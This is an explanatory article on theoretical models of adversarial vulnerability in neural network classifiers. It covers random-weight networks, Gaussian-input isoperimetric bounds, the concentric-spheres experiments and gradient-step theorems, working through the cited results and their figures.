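# Random-weight and Gaussian-input models of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

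## What are random-weight and Gaussian-input models, and why do researchers use them?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. In the best-known cases, two versions of a photograph look the same to a viewer, but the network labels one correctly and mistakes the other for an unrelated object. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) cites further cases in voice recognition and question answering.

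Adversarial vulnerability is hard to explain mathematically in trained networks. Their weights, often millions of them, come from a long optimisation on data for which nobody has a formula, and nobody can prove much about how the resulting function behaves near a given input. Theorists therefore study simplified models. In a random-weight model, they draw the network's weights from a known distribution, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve), instead of training them. In a Gaussian-input model, the inputs, or the inputs of each class, follow a Gaussian distribution. Theorists can then use probability theory to work out, often precisely, how far an input lies from one that gets a different answer.

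### How to measure an adversarial change

Most of the theory concerns classifiers with two possible answers. Such a classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel values, computes a single number f(x), and answers with the sign of f(x). A perturbation δ flips the answer if sign f(x + δ) ≠ sign f(x). For x + δ to count as an adversarial example, δ must also be small relative to x. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) states this condition as ‖δ‖ ≪ ‖x‖, and in its theorems the ratio ‖δ‖/‖x‖ goes to zero as d grows.

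Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest of them. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.01, the change has ℓ∞ norm 0.01, ℓ2 norm 0.28 and ℓ1 norm 7.84. Montanari and Wu note that experimenters often prefer ℓ∞, while the earlier theorems on random networks use ℓ2.

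Another way to measure a perturbation is to count the entries it changes, regardless of the size of each change. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, object to this measure with a simple case. Suppose the entries of x lie between −1 and 1, f(x) = w·x with no weight larger than 1/√d in absolute value, and f(x) ≥ 1. Flipping the sign of f(x) by changing a single entry then requires moving that entry by at least √d. At d = 784 the move is at least 28, which puts the entry far outside the allowed range, so the result is clearly not a legitimate image.

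The adversarial distance at an input x is the length of the smallest change to x that flips the classifier's answer. Dividing it by the norm of x gives the relative distance, which is more useful because a distance of 1 is small for an input with norm 400 but large for one with norm 2.

The remaining definition is the input gradient, ∇f(x), the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each entry of the input. (Training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the weights.) It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and for small δ

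f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

The shortest δ that brings the right-hand side to zero points along the gradient or against it and has ℓ2 length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. This formula is exact for an affine classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, because the points where f is zero form a hyperplane and the adversarial distance is the distance from x to that hyperplane. *DeepFool* (2015) points this out and uses it to build an attack on neural networks. For any other classifier the formula is an estimate, and it is good only if the gradient hardly changes within about the estimated distance of x. This property is called local linearity, and much of the theory consists of proving it.

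### The discovery, and the suspicion that networks are too linear

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them that name. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Because this problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network, they used a numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. This method found adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network, from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, then a leading image classifier.

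Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Two small networks with test errors of about 1.6% fell to zero accuracy under adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in either network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on about 5% of the images. So these networks tolerated large changes in almost every direction but failed under much smaller changes in a few directions. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets of very low probability, scattered through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain an adversarial example, even though one would lie close to nearly every test image.

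A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed nearly the opposite picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas many people had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their argument needs only a dot product. Take f(x) = w·x and allow each entry of the input to change by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every entry by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which shifts the output by ε‖w‖₁. If the weights have average absolute value a, this shift is εad, where d is the input dimension, so it grows in proportion to d. The output w·x is also a sum of d terms, but for an input that has no special relation to w, the terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, so their sum typically grows only like √d. In high dimension, the combined effect of many invisible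 changes therefore outweighs the original output.

For a network that is only roughly linear, the same reasoning suggests an attack that needs one computation of a gradient. The fast gradient sign method adds

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the loss that training minimises, here differentiated with respect to the input. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a linear softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9%, and a maxout network (a type built from piecewise-linear units) to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%. They also followed the gradient-sign direction outward from an image and found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, which is hard to square with scattered pockets.

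A single-step attack that usually succeeds shows that the gradient at x remains informative some distance from x. But ε = 0.25 is a large change, roughly four times the per-pixel change that Szegedy and colleagues needed with a proper search, though on different networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also reports contrary evidence, from exact computations of the linear pieces that trained networks form along a line. An image and its adversarial counterpart did not lie in the same piece, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. It does refute the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two points. But a function with many kinks can still be nearly straight if each kink bends it only a little, and counting pieces does not measure how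 much the gradient turns in total. The question was unsettled for trained networks, but it can be addressed by proof for random ones. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) present their theorem in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

### Three models, and three meanings of "with high probability"

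Theorems in this area nearly always hold "with high probability", and the phrase has a different meaning in each of the main models.

In random-weight models, the input x can be any input fixed in advance, and only the weights are random. "With high probability" therefore means for most draws of the network. Montanari and Wu prove that the probability of a successful attack tends to one as d grows. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), the latest result in this line, gives a probability of 0.95. Such results don't depend on the data distribution, and Daniely and Schacham use this to extend them from one input to a whole population. Suppose that for each x the attack fails on at most 1% of networks. Then, for any distribution of inputs, the attack fails on at most 1% of inputs when averaged over all networks. By Markov's inequality,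 at most 10% of networks can resist the attack on more than 10% of inputs, so most random networks are vulnerable at most inputs. This does not show that a network is vulnerable at every input at once, or at an input someone picks after looking at the weights.

In Gaussian-input models, the classifier is arbitrary, trained or not, and the input x is random. "With high probability" then means for most inputs drawn from a Gaussian or a similar distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) takes this approach. Its main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on how much a set grows when one adds every point within a given distance of it. The vulnerability comes from the geometry of the inputs. Daniely and Schacham object that if every classifier must fail, the result covers only tasks that nobody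 could solve robustly, whereas adversarial examples are puzzling because people solve the same tasks without being fooled. Montanari and Wu add that the geometric argument explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a simple gradient step finds them.

*A learner trained on Gaussian data.* Schmidt and colleagues ask how many training examples a robust classifier needs. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input is drawn from a Gaussian centred at yθ, so the two classes form round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. A learning algorithm sees n examples and outputs a classifier. When they say that a classifier has error of at most 1% with high probability, the error is the probability of misclassifying a fresh test input, and the high probability is over the training sample. The robust error is the probability that the classifier's answer differs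 from the true label y under some permitted change to the test input. An input that the classifier gets wrong from the start therefore counts towards the robust error without any change. This differs slightly from the adversarial distance, which compares the classifier's answer with its answer on the unchanged input.

Schmidt and colleagues also defend using such a crude model. They mainly prove an impossibility result, and what is impossible in a simple problem is also impossible in any richer problem that contains it. If a learner with just enough data for high ordinary accuracy must be vulnerable even on two Gaussian clouds, it should not be surprising that neural networks fail in the same way.

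### A random network with two layers

The simplest random network worth the name has one hidden layer of m units. In the form that Bubeck and colleagues use,

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to m.

Each wᵢ is a vector of d weights drawn from N(0, I/d), so its entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation function σ acts on one number at a time. The most common choice is the ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t). The input has norm √d, as it does when its entries have a typical size of 1.

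These scales keep every signal in the network at order 1 as the input dimension d and the width m grow. Each wᵢ·x is a sum of d independent Gaussians with variances xⱼ²/d, so its variance is ‖x‖²/d = 1. The output is a sum of m independent, mean-zero terms divided by √m, so it also stays at order 1. For large m, the central limit theorem makes the output approximately Gaussian, with variance equal to the average of σ(Z)² over a standard Gaussian Z. For the ReLU, that average is 1/2, so a typical output has magnitude about 0.7.

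The convention does not affect the conclusions for the ReLU. Multiplying the ReLU's argument by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number, so rescaling the weights leaves the relative size of the necessary perturbation unchanged, as Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) observe in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. For other activations, the convention can matter a great deal. Montanari and Wu give the example σ(t) = max(0, t − 1), which is zero until its argument passes 1. If the input to such a network is much shorter than √d, then with high probability every hidden unit outputs zero. The network's output is then also zero, and a small perturbation does not change it.

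Practitioners also use this scaling, or something close to it. Daniely and Schacham describe variance 1/d as standard in both theory and practice. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, notes that Gaussian weights of this kind, known as Xavier initialisation, and random orthogonal matrices are both common starting points for training. A random network is therefore both a convenient simplification and a real network as it stands before training. Any account in which training creates the vulnerability has to explain why untrained networks already have it. An untrained network has no task and its outputs have no meaning, so "vulnerable" here means only that a small change to the input flips the sign of the output.

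The theorems can also be read as claims about "most" networks, as the titles of two of the papers suggest. Among all possible weight settings, weighted by the Gaussian distribution, only a tiny share are robust to small perturbations, so robustness will not arise by chance. But training does find settings that classify photographs correctly, and those are also a tiny share, so the rarity of robust settings does not show that training cannot find them.

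### What randomness buys

The first advantage of random weights is that they make the output of the two-layer network a sum of m independent terms. Probability theory has precise tools for such sums, from the central limit theorem to explicit bounds on the chance of a large deviation. The corresponding terms in a trained network depend on one another in ways that nobody has described explicitly.

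Gaussian weights also have rotational symmetry. Multiplying a Gaussian weight matrix W by any rotation U gives a matrix WU with the same distribution, and Daniely defines a regular random layer by this property. In a fully connected network, the output at x therefore has the same distribution as the output at any other input of the same norm, so a proof for one input of norm √d applies to every input of that norm.

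In high dimensions, most of the remaining uncertainty disappears because a smooth function of many independent random quantities is almost constant, a property called concentration of measure. For example, the squared length of a single weight vector wᵢ is an average of d squared standard Gaussians, so it has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d). That standard deviation is 0.05 at d = 784 and 0.004 at d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Researchers can therefore treat the length as 1 and keep track of a small error.

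Together these properties give the distribution of the input gradient, which for a trained network one can only measure. The gradient of the two-layer network is

∇f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵢ aᵢ σ′(gᵢ) wᵢ, where gᵢ = wᵢ·x.

The gradient is hard to analyse because wᵢ appears in it twice, once directly and once inside gᵢ. Montanari and Wu deal with this by splitting each weight vector into a part along x, which gᵢ determines completely, and a part perpendicular to x. For a Gaussian vector these two parts are independent, so once the values gᵢ are known, the factors σ′(gᵢ) are fixed numbers and the perpendicular parts are still independent Gaussian vectors, whose weighted sum is also Gaussian. The gradient therefore consists of a small piece along x, with a length of order 1/√d, and a Gaussian piece perpendicular to x, whose length is close to the root mean square of the σ′(gᵢ). For the ReLU that length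 is about 0.7, the same as the typical output. Since the output and gradient are both of order 1, the estimate |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ is also of order 1, while the input has length √d. A separate proof is needed to show that the network is linear enough over a distance of order 1 for the estimate to hold.

Random networks can be simplified further when they are very wide. As the width of the hidden layers goes to infinity, the network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, is enough to describe the process, so researchers don't need to track individual weights. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) builds on this equivalence.

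### The random linear classifier

The plainest case needs no hidden layer at all, and it already contains the main effect. Let f(x) = w·x with w drawn from N(0, I/d), and fix an input of norm √d. The output is exactly a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1). The gradient is w itself at every input, with norm close to 1, and because f is linear the distance formula is exact:

adversarial distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖ ≈ |Z|, where Z is a standard Gaussian.

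The median of |Z| is about 0.67, so in half of all draws a change of length 0.67 or less flips the answer. In 95% of draws, a change of length 1.96 is enough. These lengths do not depend on the dimension d, but the input's length grows like √d, so the relative distance shrinks like 1/√d.

| | d = 784 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the input | 28 | 388 |
| Median ℓ2 distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
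| Median relative distance | 2.4% | 0.17% |
| Relative change that suffices in 95% of draws | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Median ℓ∞ distance | 0.030 | 0.0022 |
| Median step in a random direction | 28 | 388 |

Much smaller perturbations are rarely enough, since the distance falls below 0.1 in only about 8% of draws. Daniely and Mehalel use this classifier to argue that a relative distance of order 1/√d is essentially the smallest that a theorem about random networks can guarantee.

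In the ℓ∞ norm, the best change is the gradient-sign step, and the distance is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁. The average absolute value of a Gaussian with variance 1/d is √(2/π)/√d, so ‖w‖₁ is close to 0.80√d and the median distance is about 0.85/√d. For example, a black-and-white image with pixels coded −1 and +1 has norm exactly √d, and one grey level on an 8-bit scale between those values is 2/255, or about 0.008. The median ℓ∞ distance is then just under four grey levels at d = 784 and less than a third of one at d = 150,528, where rounding to 8 bits would erase the whole perturbation.

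Random noise usually has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the answer. Let v be a unit vector in a random direction. Its overlap with the weights, w·v, is roughly a Gaussian of standard deviation 1/√d, so a step of length t along v shifts the output by only about t/√d. To cancel an output of order 1, t must be of order √d. More exactly, the necessary step is √d times the ratio of two nearly independent standard Gaussians. The absolute value of that ratio has median 1, so the median step, allowing movement either forwards or backwards along v, is as long as the input itself. A step of a tenth of the input's length in a random direction flips the answer about 3% of the time. This is the simplest form of the pattern that Szegedy and colleagues saw on MNIST.

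*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for affine classifiers in general, a change in a random direction must be about √d times the adversarial distance to alter the classification. If the attacker can choose the best change within a random subspace of dimension k, the factor falls to about √(d/k). An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times the adversarial distance. For the random linear classifier at d = 150,528, that is still under 2% of the input's length.

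All of these figures depend on x being fixed before the weights are drawn. If x is instead chosen after the weights, to point along w, the adversarial distance is ‖x‖, the largest possible for a linear classifier of this form. Training creates this kind of dependence between inputs and weights. The simplest learner that Schmidt and colleagues consider is trained on one example (x, y) and uses w = yx as its weight vector, so its relative distance at that input is 1 in any dimension.

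## If the inputs are Gaussian or spherical, is every classifier vulnerable?

Theorems about random weights do not cover trained networks, because training fits the weights to the data. Several results from 2018 instead assume random inputs, so they hold for any classifier, even one trained on the same distribution as the test inputs. If that distribution is Gaussian and the classifier gets even a small share of inputs wrong, most inputs lie close to a misclassified one.

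### The isoperimetric inequality and a 1% error rate

Let x be a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, so that its norm is close to √d, and let A be any set of inputs with probability μ. Now enlarge A by adding every point within distance ε of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, gives

P(x lies within ε of A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε).

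Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Equality holds when A is a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat boundary. Any other set with the same probability, such as a ball or a collection of small, separate regions, has at least as much probability within the same distance of it.

Suppose A is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and it contains 1% of all inputs. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the right-hand side reaches Φ(0) = 1/2 at ε = 2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. This distance is 8.3% of the typical norm at d = 784 and 0.6% at d = 150,528. At least 99% of inputs lie within twice the distance, 4.65.

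As with the random linear classifier, the distance does not depend on d, while the input's length grows like √d. For the half-space, the distance stays fixed because the boundary lies 2.33 from the origin along one axis, and an input's coordinate on that axis has a standard Gaussian distribution for every d.

Better accuracy helps surprisingly little:

| Error rate | Half of inputs lie within | Share of norm, d = 784 | Share of norm, d = 150,528 |
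|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 17% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 21% | 1.5% |

The error rate would have to be below about 0.26% at d = 784 for half of the inputs to be more than 10% of their norm away from the nearest error. At d = 150,528 it would have to be below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is too low for any test to confirm.

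The inequality also applies without any notion of a correct answer. Suppose a classifier gives each of two answers to half of the inputs. Applying the inequality to each half shows that at least a fraction 2Φ(ε) − 1 of inputs lie within ε of a point with the other answer. This fraction is one half at ε = 0.67 and 95% at ε = 1.96, the same as for the random linear classifier. The figures match because a linear classifier divides the space into two half-spaces, which is the most robust division possible. On Gaussian inputs, therefore, no balanced classifier with a curved boundary can be more robust than a linear one, which fits poorly with the suspicion that networks fail because they are too linear.

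### Two concentric spheres

A high-dimensional Gaussian vector has nearly constant length, so Gaussian inputs behave almost like inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One class has norm 1 and the other has norm 1.3, so a perfect classifier only has to measure length.

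Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors by moving a point along the gradient, returning it to its sphere after each step so that its correct label could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

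Their explanation is a spherical version of the inequality. Among error sets of a given probability, the one farthest on average from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the part of the sphere that a half-space cuts off. The average distance from a random point of the unit sphere to a cap of probability μ is roughly −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d, so no classifier with error rate μ can have a larger average distance to its errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures on varying amounts of data and found distances close to this limit wherever the error rate was high enough to measure. The network with no observed errors seems to fall somewhat short of the limit, which would be about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million.

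A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have an error near almost every input. It uses the activation σ(t) = t², so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every input correctly exactly when every αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients lay outside that range. A random input's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can cause an error by shifting some of that length onto the axes with the worst coefficients.

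With unlimited fresh data, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and made no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses features based on distances between data points to build a near-perfect classifier for this problem from a modest amount of data, and the classifier stays near-perfect under attack. Spherical data therefore does not make a classifier vulnerable unless the classifier also makes some errors.

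### Generated images, cubes and concentrated spaces

Photographs are not Gaussian vectors, but generative networks turn Gaussian vectors into pictures that resemble photographs. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* assumes that the data arise in this way: draw z from a standard Gaussian in k dimensions, then output the image g(z). In the simplest case, the generator g has Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. The proof takes each class of images back to the set of vectors z that produce it, applies the Gaussian inequality there, and returns through g, which stretches distances by at most L. If no class has more than half the total probability, then the share of images at which a change of length η or less flips the classifier's answer is at least

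1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. When the images are scaled to a typical norm of √k, where k is the number of random inputs to the generator, a change of 2L is relatively small if L is much less than √k. The dimension that matters is k rather than the number of pixels.

The same argument gives perturbations that transfer from one classifier to another. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, a single perturbation flips both answers on a share of images at most 2δ smaller than before.

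Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator and assume only that the classes are not packed too tightly. Their main setting is the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest value that the probability density of a class reaches, on a scale where the uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, then with probability at least

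1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

it either gets a random image from the class wrong or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε of it. For a uniformly spread class, ε = 1 already gives more than 99.9%, in a cube whose diagonal is √d. The ℓ∞ version has the same right-hand side and is much less useful, because an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into plain grey. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets do grow almost this slowly in the ℓ∞ norm, so a better proof would not remove the weakness.

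*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the most general result. It defines α(b) as the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would form a set of probability at least one half, and all but a fraction α(b) of inputs would lie within b of that set. Since the errors make up more than α(b), at least one error would lie within b of the set, which contradicts how the set was defined. Applying concentration a second time extends the conclusion from half of the inputs to nearly all of them.

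This proof needs only a bound on α, not an exact isoperimetric inequality. Such bounds exist for spheres, Gaussians, cubes and all products of independent coordinates. They also exist for the group of rotations, which Daniely later used to study random convolutional networks. In each case, a perturbation of relative size about 1/√d is enough if the error rate stays fixed as d grows.

### What the theorems leave open

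These theorems apply to a classifier without errors only if it has two sizeable classes. On Gaussian inputs with two equally common classes, the correct labelling is itself a balanced classifier, so half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of a point whose correct label is different. A classifier that changes its answer there may be correct. Daniely and Schacham therefore object that such results cover only tasks nobody could solve robustly. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* accepts this point and infers that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional Gaussian input.

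Montanari and Wu object that an input's closeness to an error doesn't explain how an attacker finds that error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly answers this objection by giving polynomial-time attacks for inputs with independent coordinates, whenever the error rate is not vanishingly small. But polynomial time can still mean far more computation than the single gradient computation that works in practice.

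The strongest assumption is that the data are spread out. For example, a class that fills a smaller cube with half the side length has density U = 2ᵈ. At d = 784, the cube theorem gives no guarantee for this class until ε reaches about 9.3, whereas a random point in the full cube has norm of about 16. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) calls a distribution localised if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with d, as in this example. The theorems don't cover localised data, so a robust classifier may exist, but only if the classes are also far enough apart.

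### Are photographs spread out enough?

Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of dimension from that of spread by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that this cannot change the best achievable robustness, because the unavoidable perturbation and the image both become b times as long. Yet ordinarily trained classifiers became easier to fool as the images grew. With adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to make it fail, doubling the side of the image doubled the perturbation that the network withstood, as expected from the proof. So the greater fragility of the ordinary classifiers came from their training and not from the dimension.

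Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the photographs being more spread out, since their neighbouring pixels are less alike. That is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways, and the comparison does not measure spread.

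Gilmer and colleagues tested MNIST more directly by looking for a set that holds 1% of the digits and stays as far as possible from the rest. A half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most has an average distance of 6.59. The average distance to the nearest error was 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate. The true distances for the networks are probably somewhat smaller, because an attack can miss the nearest error. Even so, the results show that robustness on MNIST can improve a great deal without any gain in accuracy.

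For colour images, too, the generator bound is much larger than the perturbations that fooled the networks tested. With a generator that has 100 random inputs, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* predicts that at least a quarter of CIFAR-10 images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of their norm. Perturbations of about 0.02% were enough to fool two ordinary networks on a quarter of the images, and about 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network. Part of the gap may come from overestimating how much the generator stretches distances, but a limit of 10% cannot explain why networks fail at 0.02%.

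*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced the first general method, with a proof of convergence, for estimating concentration from samples. The method searches for a set that holds a given share of the images and gains as few as possible when enlarged. In most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting limits on robustness were far above what the best adversarially trained networks achieved. For CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the best set grew to 18.1% of the images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched among half-spaces and, under the same constraint on ordinary error, found a set that grew to only 6.3%. A classifier whose errors formed that set would still be right on 93.7% of images under attack, almost as many as without an attack. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important reason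 why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets.

That classifier is hypothetical. Its construction uses the correct label of every image outside the chosen set, and nobody has shown that a learner could find it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that these estimates ignore labels, so they allow errors where no sensible classifier would make them. The realistic limit may therefore be well below 93.7%. But this does not support concentration as an explanation, because whatever lowers the limit must come from the labels or the learner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, similarly treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

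### Noise around a single image

Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph creates a Gaussian distribution around it, whatever the distribution of photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this to connect adversarial examples with errors on noisy images. For a linear classifier, the connection is exact. If noise of standard deviation σ per pixel causes errors on a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far.

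Ford and colleagues then tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error it found was close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and the attack found one at 0.189. However, an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error in noise can be a poor predictor of the distance to another kind.

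The isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier, linear or not, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit. To move errors much farther from noisy images, a defence must therefore reduce μ, the error rate in noise. Several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken did not reduce it, so measuring the error rate in noise is an easy first test of a new defence.

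The theorem does not cover the clean image to which the noise is added. For that image, the link between errors in noise and vulnerability to small perturbations depends on a nearly flat boundary between the classes, and it can fail. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat. For the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues observed that the boundary was nearly flat but did not prove it.

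## Why does one small gradient step flip a random two-layer network?

The isoperimetric theorems attribute adversarial examples to the inputs. Daniely and Schacham wanted a theorem that attributes them to the network, so they made the weights random and left the inputs arbitrary. Such a theorem also applies to tasks that some other classifier solves robustly. For example, suppose a task has only two inputs, √d·u and −√d·u, where u is a unit vector. The classifier sign(u·x) tells them apart, and its adversarial distance at each is √d, the full length of the input. But a random network, drawn independently of u, will very probably change its answer within a distance of about order 1 from both inputs.

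Daniely and Schacham were inspired by *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, in which Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) measured a change by the number of input entries altered. They argued that if a ReLU network sorts inputs into K classes, changing roughly K entries of an input is enough to reach any chosen class. On MNIST, they found sets of 11 pixels whose values they could change to move a network from a confident correct answer to a confident answer of any other digit. But they let each entry take any real value, and they describe their search method as slower and more complicated than following a gradient. Daniely and Schacham wanted a change of small Euclidean length that a gradient method finds, since attackers nearly always use gradients.

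### Networks whose layers shrink

Their theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The input moves continuously in the direction that pushes the output towards zero fastest, and this direction changes as the gradient changes. The theorem applies to any fixed non-zero input x and a fully connected ReLU network with random Gaussian weights. It assumes that the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's width goes to zero as d grows, while the width of the last hidden layer still goes to infinity. Then, with probability tending to one, gradient flow of length Õ(‖x‖/√d) flips the sign of the output. The tilde hides a logarithmic factor, which is √(log d) in the proof.

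The proof shows that the gradient can't become small anywhere near x. For an input of norm √d, the output is at most √(log d) in absolute value with high probability. If the gradient's norm stays above a constant c throughout the ball of radius √(log d)/c around x, gradient flow of that length shifts the output by at least √(log d), so the output crosses zero.

Daniely and Schacham bound the gradient from below using what they call surjective matrices. A matrix W with m rows and d columns is c-surjective if the image of the d-dimensional unit ball under W contains the m-dimensional ball of radius c. Equivalently, the smallest singular value of W is at least c, so the transpose Wᵀ never shrinks a vector to less than c times its length.

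For two layers this gives the bound almost at once. Call a hidden unit, or neuron, active at a point y if wᵢ·y > 0. The gradient at y is Wᵀ applied to a vector with one entry per neuron, which is aᵢ/√m for the active neurons and zero for the others. That vector has length √p(y), where p(y) is the share of neurons that are active, so

‖∇f(y)‖ ≥ s(W) · √p(y),

where s(W) is the smallest singular value of W. For Gaussian weights of variance 1/d, it is close to 1 − √(m/d).

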